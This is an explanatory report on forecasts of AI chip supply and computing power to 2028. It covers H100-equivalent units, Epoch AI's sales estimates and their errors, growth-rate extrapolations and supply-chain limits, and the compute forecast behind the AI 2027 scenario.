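# Forecasts of AI Chip Numbers to 2028 and What They Say About Future AI Capabilities

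## What do forecasts of AI compute count?

Forecasts of AI compute are estimates of how much computing power ("compute") the world will have for artificial intelligence at some future date. Research groups, banks, chip analysts and AI companies all make them, and they count different things: chips, dollars, gigawatts of electricity, or the arithmetic that the chips can do. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps an open database of AI chip sales. Many readers of these forecasts want to know how capable AI systems will be in 2027 or 2028. Getting from a compute forecast to a capability forecast takes several steps, and the units change along the way.

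### From wafer to data center

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor designed to do the many parallel calculations that AI requires. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

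Each chip begins as a set of design files, and designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Most designers own no factory, so they send the files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon typically 300 mm across, and then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies are defective. The share that work is called the yield, and raising it gives a factory more chips from the same number of wafers.

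A bare die is of little use without memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and HBM into one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and it appears often in supply forecasts because analysts use TSMC's packaging capacity to estimate how many chips each designer can get.

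The finished package goes onto a board and into a server, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment. The server goes into a data center, which supplies power and cooling. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, but the switches, fans and cooling plant need electricity too. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a million such chips need about 2 gigawatts. To compare an announced "1-gigawatt data center" with an announced "million chips", a reader needs to know whether the gigawatt figure covers the whole data center or only the chips.

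### Chip counts and computing power

Counting chips is the obvious approach, and it misleads, since one chip may do fifteen times the arithmetic of another. Forecasters mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e) instead: the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on a chip's specification sheet, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. So:

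1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e

The table below gives the ratio for several other chips. All the ratios except the TPUv7's are calculated from the unit and H100e totals in the chip-sales table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (made for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 6.7 million |
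| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 5.0 million |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 3.2 million |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 1.3 million |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 1 million |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 0.76 million |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 0.43 million |

Counting chips can give a very different result from measuring their computing power. Epoch estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 416,000 TPU v5e chips while Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s (a close relative with the same rated speed). Google received three-quarters as many chips as Nvidia sold, but they had only 15% of the computing power. The two measures can also grow at different rates as newer chips replace older ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in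 its second. The computing power of those shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the mix shifted toward more powerful models.

The H100e is a unit of rated speed, and real workloads reach only part of that speed. The share they reach, called utilization, varies with the software, the job, and how fast memory and the network can supply the processor with data. Running models, as opposed to training them, depends so heavily on memory and the links between chips that *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced a separate index to account for them. Li reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e can therefore be right about computing power and still understate how much AI the chips can run.

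### Speed and work

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. (The letters stand for "floating-point operation", though people also apply the term loosely to integer arithmetic.) The similar-looking FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed, as miles per hour measures a car's. The amount of work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the total used to train one model is its training compute.

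To get from speed to work, multiply by time and by utilization. An H100 has a rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Suppose a company runs 100,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at a utilization of 40%, a figure chosen here only for illustration:

100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Twice as many chips running for half as long do the same total computation. The size of the largest training run therefore depends on the chip stock, how many chips one developer can gather for one job, and how long that developer is willing to wait.

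To be comparable, two FLOP/s figures must also refer to the same number format. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's throughput, so an H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. Epoch uses 8-bit figures throughout because it understands that format to be in wide use for both training and running models.

### Stock, additions and doubling times

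The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips sold or in service at a given date. Additions are the computing power of chips sold in a quarter or a year. Reports often give a growth rate without making clear whether it applies to the stock or to additions.

Growth rates come either as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time, and converting between them is simple. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T months it has grown by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time in months:

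T = 12 / log₂(g)

For g = 2.5, log₂(2.5) is about 1.32, so the quantity doubles roughly every 9 months. For g = 3.3, log₂(3.3) is about 1.72, so it doubles roughly every 7 months. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the starting amount by 6.25 and the second by almost 11.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total available computing capacity, the stock, had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 it estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. The two estimates are compatible because the first covers the stock and includes the 2023 surge, while the second covers only new sales after that year. An extrapolation to 2028 depends on which period the future will resemble, and the more recent one seems the safer guide.

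With growth this fast, old chips add little to the total. If annual additions grow 2.5-fold every year and this year's additions are 1, last year's were 0.4, the year before's were 0.16, and the sum over all years is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. This year's chips then make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and this year's and last year's together make up 84%. This is why Epoch can leave retirements out of its stock estimate with little error, even though people disagree about how long AI chips last. If growth slowed sharply, the error would grow, because older chips would make up more of the total.

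The gap between chips sold and chips running matters more. Epoch tries to count chips that are ready to install, which may take more time to come online. For example, in early January 2026 the Epoch researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, could not confirm that a million Trainium2 chips were operating at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, but thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired them. Accounting also adds a delay. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation of chips, Rubin, by the autumn of 2026, but had recognized no Rubin sales as of the fiscal quarter that ended in July. A dip in the sales data at such a time may only reflect a lull between generations.

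### What the chips do

AI companies use their compute mainly for training, inference and research experiments. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on its training data and tasks. Inference is running the finished model, whether for paying customers or inside the company. Research experiments are trial runs that show developers which designs and training methods are worth using at full scale. The same chips can often do all three, so companies choose how to divide them and can change the split from month to month. Databases of chip sales don't record this split.

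Developers also find ways to get more from the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A company that has doubled its chips and tripled its algorithmic efficiency since then has six times the effective compute.

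### Two measures of capability

Linking chip forecasts to AI capabilities requires a measure of what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number per model. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch acknowledges that some scores may be inflated because developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks.

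The other common measure is the time horizon, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard a task the model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rules out reading it as the length of time the model can work unattended.

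Time horizons have become harder to measure as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November and found models weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore need not mean steady progress in the difficulty of the tasks models can do.

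### From spending to capability

Predicting future AI capabilities from a chip forecast involves five quantities: spending, chips, running capacity, compute for new models, and capability. Any of the four steps from one quantity to the next can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. **Spending to chips.** The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center owners, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They report capital expenditure (capex), which here goes mainly on chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. How much compute a dollar buys depends heavily on the seller. Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2 it has made, by one analyst estimate that You and colleagues cite, or about $6,000 per H100e. An H100 from Nvidia costs more than $20,000.
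2. **Chips to running capacity.** A chip in a warehouse trains nothing. It needs a building and a power supply, and both can arrive late.
3. **Running capacity to compute for new models.** Customers' requests compete with training and experiments for the same machines, and much of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that are not building frontier models at all. Epoch AI thinks that most of it probably does not go to frontier AI.
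4. **Compute for new models to capability.** More compute generally produces better models, but how much better is an empirical question, and gains in algorithmic efficiency can raise capability with no new chips.

Each link multiplies the others, so a modest change in one can outweigh a careful estimate of another. For example, a chip forecast might imply that running capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, or 6.25-fold over two years. It would not cover the share of that capacity that goes to new models, or gains in algorithmic efficiency. If that share halved over the two years, compute for new models would grow only 3.1-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled, effective compute would grow 9.4-fold.

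## How many AI chips are there, and how do we know?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had shipped AI chips with a combined rated speed equal to about 20 million H100s. By the middle of 2026, the total was probably near 32 million. Most chip companies publish revenue but not unit sales, so Epoch AI infers the number of chips from financial reports, price estimates and occasional remarks by executives. The evidence is much better for some companies than for others, and it is best for Nvidia, which supplied about 65% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*.

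### Nvidia: dividing revenue by price

Every quarter Nvidia reports its data-center revenue and splits it into networking and "compute", the category that contains the AI chips. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $102.3 billion in the year that ended in January 2025. The next nine months brought in another $111 billion. Epoch AI converts these sums into chips in four steps:

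1. Take out the few percent of compute revenue that comes from software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often comment on the mix when they present results.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.
4. Move the results from Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, on the assumption that sales ran at a constant rate within each.

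For example, Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, brought in about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At around $37,000 a chip, that is roughly 300,000 chips. Most of that fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists about 201,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024 and the rest in the first quarter of 2025.

Prices are the weakest input. Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips, large buyers negotiate discounts, and some customers buy whole servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU. If Nvidia sold every chip inside a complete server, dividing its revenue by the bare chip price would greatly overestimate the number of chips. Epoch AI thinks that other companies assemble most of the servers,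 and its price ranges are wide enough to allow for some that Nvidia assembles. For 2024 it uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 and $10,000 to $15,000 for the H20. For a B200, the first high-volume Blackwell chip, it uses $33,000 to $42,000.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test such estimates. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs through October 2025, leaving out China. In Epoch's model, Hopper chips account for about $126 billion of compute revenue, at an average price of around $30,000:

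$126 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 4.2 million chips

The full model, which lets the price change from year to year, gives 4.3 million, within 8% of Huang's round figure of 4 million.

Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which implies only $25,000 a chip. At that price, $126 billion would have bought 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. Epoch AI suggests that Huang may have rounded the revenue too, or that its own $126 billion figure includes some server parts and some sales of the L40, a less powerful data-center GPU that it does not count separately.

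The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch had already used Huang's count to set the prices in its model, which made a match more likely. The H100 reportedly cost $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024. Epoch chose a higher price range for 2024 and 2025, partly to allow for server revenue and partly because of Huang's disclosure.

The model did worse on Blackwell, which is a harder test. It estimated that 2.54 million chips had shipped through October 2025, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 of the newer B300s. Huang said 6 million, but he counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so his figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. The model's estimate is about 15% lower. Rounding does not explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages would contain only about 5 million dies.

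Epoch offers a few possible reasons for the difference. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would be consistent with its slightly high Hopper count. Its Blackwell prices may be too high. Or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper variants than Epoch assumed. In that case, the missing chips would also be slower, so the error in computing power would be smaller than the error in the number of chips. Epoch did not adjust its model to remove the difference.

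### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has made. Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its AI semiconductor revenue without separating custom processors from networking products or one customer from another. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate Broadcom's revenue from TPUs before it can estimate the number of chips. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI revenue in 2024, and its executives said that custom processors made up roughly 65% to 70% of it, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other large customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

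TPUs have no market price, so Epoch builds one from the parts: the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, the advanced packaging, and the board and power components. It puts the manufacturing cost of a TPUv7 at $4,600 to $5,500. It then adds Broadcom's profit, using the formula

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If a chip costs Broadcom $5,000 and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $12,500. Broadcom's margin could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 65%, which gives a price of $10,000 to about $14,300. One research firm estimated the price at only $8,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips than at Epoch's median estimate of $12,000.

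Epoch must also estimate which TPU versions Broadcom was making in each quarter, and for this it relies heavily on conversations with experts. To account for all these unknowns, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every input from its plausible range and calculates the number of chips. The estimate is the median result, and the interval covers the central 90% of results.

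Epoch's first estimate for Amazon was far off. Epoch started with two Amazon data-center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that serve the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that about a million Trainium2 chips were running there at the end of 2025. To estimate the world total, Epoch had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were on those campuses (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60% to 90%). A model with those ranges gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and an interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. In January 2026, Epoch published a still higher estimate of 2.5 million and noted in its table that it was relatively confident the total exceeded 2 million.

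A month later Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI adopted the company's number and left its own error, a factor of 1.8, on the page. The visible data centers gave a sound minimum here, but the error came from extrapolating from them to everything else.

Outsiders can't work out Huawei's chip numbers from company accounts, so Epoch weighs other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910-series chips, most of them the faster 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and the 910C. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch preferred SemiAnalysis's estimate because it was more detailed, and settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, or about 530,000 H100e in computing power.

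AMD and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count. AMD disclosed that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch divides that revenue by price to estimate the number of chips, as it does for Nvidia. Cambricon publishes its unit sales, which were 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. This is one of the best-documented counts in the database. About 110,000 of those chips were its main AI chip, which has about a quarter of an H100's rated speed, so they add less than 30,000 H100e to the world total.

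### How wrong could the total be?

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the database's 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate. The intervals are wider when the evidence is weaker. For Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the first quarter of 2024, the January table has a range of 467,000 to 647,000 chips. For Google's TPUv7 in the third quarter of 2025, when production was just starting, the range is 24,000 to 78,000. Epoch calls its Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled", and the January table had no interval for Trainium2, the chip Epoch misjudged most.

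How much a miscount affects the total depends on the computing power of the chips. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 1.1 million chips (80%) too high, but at 0.67 H100e each, that is only about 0.7 million H100e. The estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell was 460,000 chips (15%) too low. At about 2.5 H100e each, those chips could add up to 1.2 million H100e, which is a larger error in the total.

The database also omits some chips, such as Microsoft's and Meta's own processors and those sold by startups like Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but this figure is based partly on the researchers' general sense of the industry.

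Growth rates are more reliable than totals. If Epoch overestimated Nvidia's prices by 15% every year, each year's chip count would be too low by the same proportion, but the growth rate would still be correct. Only errors that change over time distort the trend, such as a price estimate that is accurate for one chip generation but not the next.

### From 15 million to more than 30 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e when the database went public on January 8, 2026. By then, the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the B300 brought in more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

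That launch total missed part of 2025 because the Nvidia data ended in October and the Google data in early November. Sales for the full fourth quarter were about 4.5 million H100e, according to Voronoi. After adding the missing data and correcting Amazon's number, Epoch AI estimated cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e, more than half of them in 2025.

By coincidence, the number of physical chips was also about 20 million at that point. Millions of slower chips, such as the H20 and the TPU v5e, offset the faster Blackwells, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100.

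The data that Epoch published in November 2026 allow an estimate for the middle of that year. Adding up the January table through June 2025, with the Trainium2 figures lowered to fit Amazon's disclosure, gives about 12.2 million H100e. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the rated computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold, as Li found:

12.2 million × 2.6 ≈ 32 million H100e

By this estimate, the world added about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026. If the second half only matched that, the total would pass 40 million by the end of the year. These totals count every chip in the database since 2022, including any that owners have since retired.

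### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

Epoch's January estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year goes back to 2022, while its October estimate of 2.5-fold, in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, starts in 2024. The estimates differ because they cover different periods. Both measure how fast quarterly additions were growing, since the January figure came from a regression on quarterly sales, even though its headline referred to total capacity.

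For the January estimate, Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of each quarter's H100e sales against time and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the yearly growth multiple, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The fit assumes a constant growth rate from 2022 to 2025, but the rate varied. The table below shows how much computing power Nvidia and Google added in the last quarter of each year. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Epoch's January table, and those for 2025 come from Voronoi.

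| Quarter | Nvidia (H100e) | Google (H100e) | Both | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | 14,000 | 91,000 | |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 84,000 | 534,000 | 5.9× |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238,000 | 283,000 | 1,521,000 | 2.9× |
| Q4 2025 | 2,960,000 | 976,000 | 3,936,000 | 2.6× |

Growth was unusually fast in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when Nvidia was ramping up the H100 from almost nothing. A single trend line through 2023 and the slower years after it gives an average rate that is too low for 2023 and too high for the later years.

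The table leaves out the other designers because Epoch AI's data for them begin only in 2024. Adding them partway through makes growth between 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. Epoch expected this to have a minimal effect on its 3.3 figure because these companies made less than 10% of chips at the start of 2024. But in Epoch's table, AMD, Huawei and Amazon supplied about 25% of the computing power added in the first quarter of 2024. Some of that was an overestimate for Amazon, but the missing earlier data probably still raised the January growth rate a little.

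Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia chips alone had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024 looks more like a return to roughly that pace than a slump.

Whether growth has slowed further since 2024 is unclear. Epoch AI sees some signs that it has, but they are not statistically significant, so they could be ordinary quarter-to-quarter variation. They could also reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

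A slowdown in growth would be hard to detect from quarterly data. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is an increase of about 26% each quarter. If growth slowed to 2-fold a year, which would greatly change any forecast, the quarterly increase would still be about 19%. Nvidia's quarterly increases between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 were 49%, 37%, 12% and 25%. With swings that large and only about ten quarters of data since the start of 2024, a difference of seven percentage points is easy to miss.

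### The same chips in a different unit

All of these growth rates are based on rated speed and would differ in another unit. Li's index for running models, the Inference Performance Index, starts from operations per second and also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Memory matters because a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from its memory. Unless the chip serves many requests together, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time because the data has not arrived. The amount of memory limits how many requests the chip can serve together. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which leaves 10 for the text of the conversations in progress. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, which leaves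 71, about seven times as much. Yet both chips have the same rated speed, and each counts as 1 H100e.

AI agents make the problem worse. An agent works through a task in many steps, reading files and the results of its own actions, and the chip has to keep all of that text in memory until the task ends.

Communication between chips matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split them across many, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. A typical H100 server links eight GPUs with fast connections. The most common Blackwell system links 72 in one rack, so a much larger model can run without sending data over the slower network between servers.

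Using this index, Li found that agent-running capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled about every five and a half months, while rated computing power took almost nine months to double. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and that Blackwell chips now supply nearly three-quarters of the agent-running capacity.

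The gap between the two growth rates shows how much better the new chips are at running agents. If both measures of the 2025 stock are set to 1, the world added 1.6 units of rated computing power and 3.6 units of agent-running capacity over the following year. Each H100e added that year could therefore do about 2.25 times as much agent work (3.6 ÷ 1.6) as the average H100e already in the stock.

The 4.6 figure applies only to running agents. In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once and its arithmetic units stay much busier, so rated speed more accurately reflects how much the new chips add.

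## How is a forecast of AI chips to 2028 made?

Forecasters have three ways to reach a number for 2028. They can extend the past growth rate, assuming that whatever drove it will continue. They can add up what the supply chain will be able to make and assume that buyers will take all of it. Or they can divide expected spending by the price of computing power, which works only if factories can fill the orders and the price keeps falling at a known rate.

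Many forecasts combine past growth rates, supply bottlenecks and announced data centers, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* does. It also draws heavily on the older forecast behind the scenario AI 2027, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Extending the trend

Extrapolation needs three numbers: the stock at the start (S), the latest year's additions (A), and the factor by which additions grow each year (g). Starting from the end of 2025, the world adds A × g in 2026, A × g² in 2027 and A × g³ in 2028. So:

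stock at the end of 2028 = S + A(g + g² + g³)

S is about 20 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.3 million, two-thirds of the total, must have been added that year. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, with Amazon's chips corrected and the full fourth quarter included, gives 13.7 million. The table below uses 13.5 million for A and shows the stock in millions of H100e, before retirements.

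| Yearly growth in additions (g) | g + g² + g³ | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 9.5 | 43 | 82 | 148 |
| 2.5× | 24.4 | 54 | 138 | 349 |
| 3.3× | 50.1 | 65 | 212 | 697 |

The middle row uses the growth rate that You reported in October 2026 for the period since 2024. The bottom row uses Epoch's January 2026 rate, which includes the 2023 surge. The top row is roughly what would happen if spending on chips kept growing by 70% a year but chips stopped getting cheaper.

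Almost all of the spread comes from g. If annual additions grow 2.5-fold each year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 make up only 6% of the 2028 total, so a better count of them would barely improve the forecast. A 10% error in A changes the total by about 9%. But if additions only double each year, the total falls by 40%, to 209 million, and the quarterly sales data are too noisy to rule that out.

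A confidence interval around the trend line measures how well a straight line fits past sales, but leaves out the chance that growth will change. Epoch's January growth rate had a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which would put the 2028 stock between 420 million and 1.2 billion H100e. Epoch's newer estimate of 2.5 is already below that interval.

Sales in 2026 give some guidance on how fast annual additions are growing. Li's figure for growth in the stock implies that the world added about 12 million H100e in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's table, again with Amazon corrected, has about 5.5 million for the first half of 2025, so additions grew about 2.2-fold. This number is shaky because it depends on the difference between two large estimates, and the lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips may have lowered it. Google's chips suggest faster growth. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*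 estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Their total computing power was roughly three times that of the TPUs it shipped a year earlier. Growth of between 2 and 2.5 times a year fits the recent evidence best.

One public crowd forecast, Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), was much lower, at 64.8 million H100e, but only three people had contributed to it. The stock was probably near 32 million H100e by the middle of 2026. Even if sales in the second half of that year only matched the first, a total of 64.8 million would require 2027 sales to be lower than 2026 sales, measured by computing power, which looks unlikely.

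All of these totals count chips sold, and chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Delays would matter just as much in 2028. At 2.5-fold annual growth, more than a third of the chips added that year would arrive in the last quarter, so a one-quarter delay would cut the number running at the end of the year from 349 million to about 277 million H100e.

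### Adding up what factories can make

A supply-chain model estimates chip output from factory capacity. Each finished AI chip needs a processor die, time on an advanced-packaging line and several stacks of HBM, and whichever is scarcest limits output. Suppose the world can make enough dies for 12 million chips in a year, enough packaging for 9 million and enough HBM for 10 million (made-up numbers). Output is then 9 million chips, and another wafer factory would not raise it. Expanding packaging capacity by a third, to 12 million, would raise output only to 10 million, because HBM would become the limit.

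This kind of model can reveal a limit before it shows up in sales data, which a trend line can't do. But the forecaster has to predict how fast each part of the supply chain will expand.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released AI 2027 in April 2025 as a detailed story of very rapid AI progress. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out the chip supply behind it and split growth into two factors:

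1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.23 a year

Dean rounds this to 2.25. At that rate, about 10 million H100e would grow to roughly 100 million over the 33 months from March 2025 to December 2027.

Efficiency here means computing power per unit of chip area. Dean took its growth rate, 1.35-fold a year, from a historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected a Rubin chip to do about six times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100 while using about 2.4 times as much silicon. The extra silicon is counted as production, so efficiency rises by a factor of 6 ÷ 2.4, or 2.5, in three years. Growth of 1.35-fold a year gives almost the same result, about 2.46.

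For production, Dean considered three possible limits.

- **Packaging.** TSMC's advanced-packaging capacity had reportedly grown 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and the company planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double its capacity every year. Newer chips are harder to package, though, so Dean divided the growth by 1.2 and arrived at about 1.65.
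- **Memory.** The reasoning for HBM is nearly identical. Production had also grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix projected growth in demand of 1.6-fold a year. Dean again assumed a doubling and again divided by 1.2, because manufacturers were moving from stacks of 8 memory layers to stacks of 12 and 16.
- **Wafers.** AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the lines by 2027. Dean therefore expected wafers to become the limit only after 2027, when they would slow production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

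The main rows of Dean's forecast fit together as follows.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Additions (H100e) | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year-end (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

Multiplying the top two rows gives the additions, apart from rounding. Epoch AI's later count for the end of 2025 was 20 million, slightly higher than Dean's.

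The historical trend would give 2.2 in the last column, but Dean raised it to 2.4 because AI companies in the scenario begin to automate chip design in 2027. The change adds only about 5 million H100e, but it means the chip forecast already depends on some of the AI progress it is supposed to help predict.

Dean's forecast ends in 2027, but extending it by a year is easy. Take Epoch's 13.5 million H100e of additions in 2025, let them grow 2.23-fold in 2026 and 2027, and then let the wafer limit reduce growth to 1.35 × 1.25, or about 1.69-fold, in 2028:

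- 2026: 13.5 million × 2.23 ≈ 30 million
- 2027: 30 million × 2.23 ≈ 67 million
- 2028: 67 million × 1.69 ≈ 113 million

With the 20 million from before 2026, the stock reaches about 230 million at the end of 2028. If wafers never became the limit, it would reach about 266 million.

The division by 1.2 affects the forecast more than the wafer limit does. Dean gives reasons for it, such as lower yields and the need to refit production lines, but the size of the adjustment is a judgment. Without it, additions would grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2027, and the 2028 stock would be about 320 million H100e, 90 million more than with it.

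The evidence so far supports the order in which Dean expected the limits to appear. In a March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala found that packaging and HBM, not processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. This doesn't establish when wafers will become scarce, which is what matters for 2028.

### Following each chip

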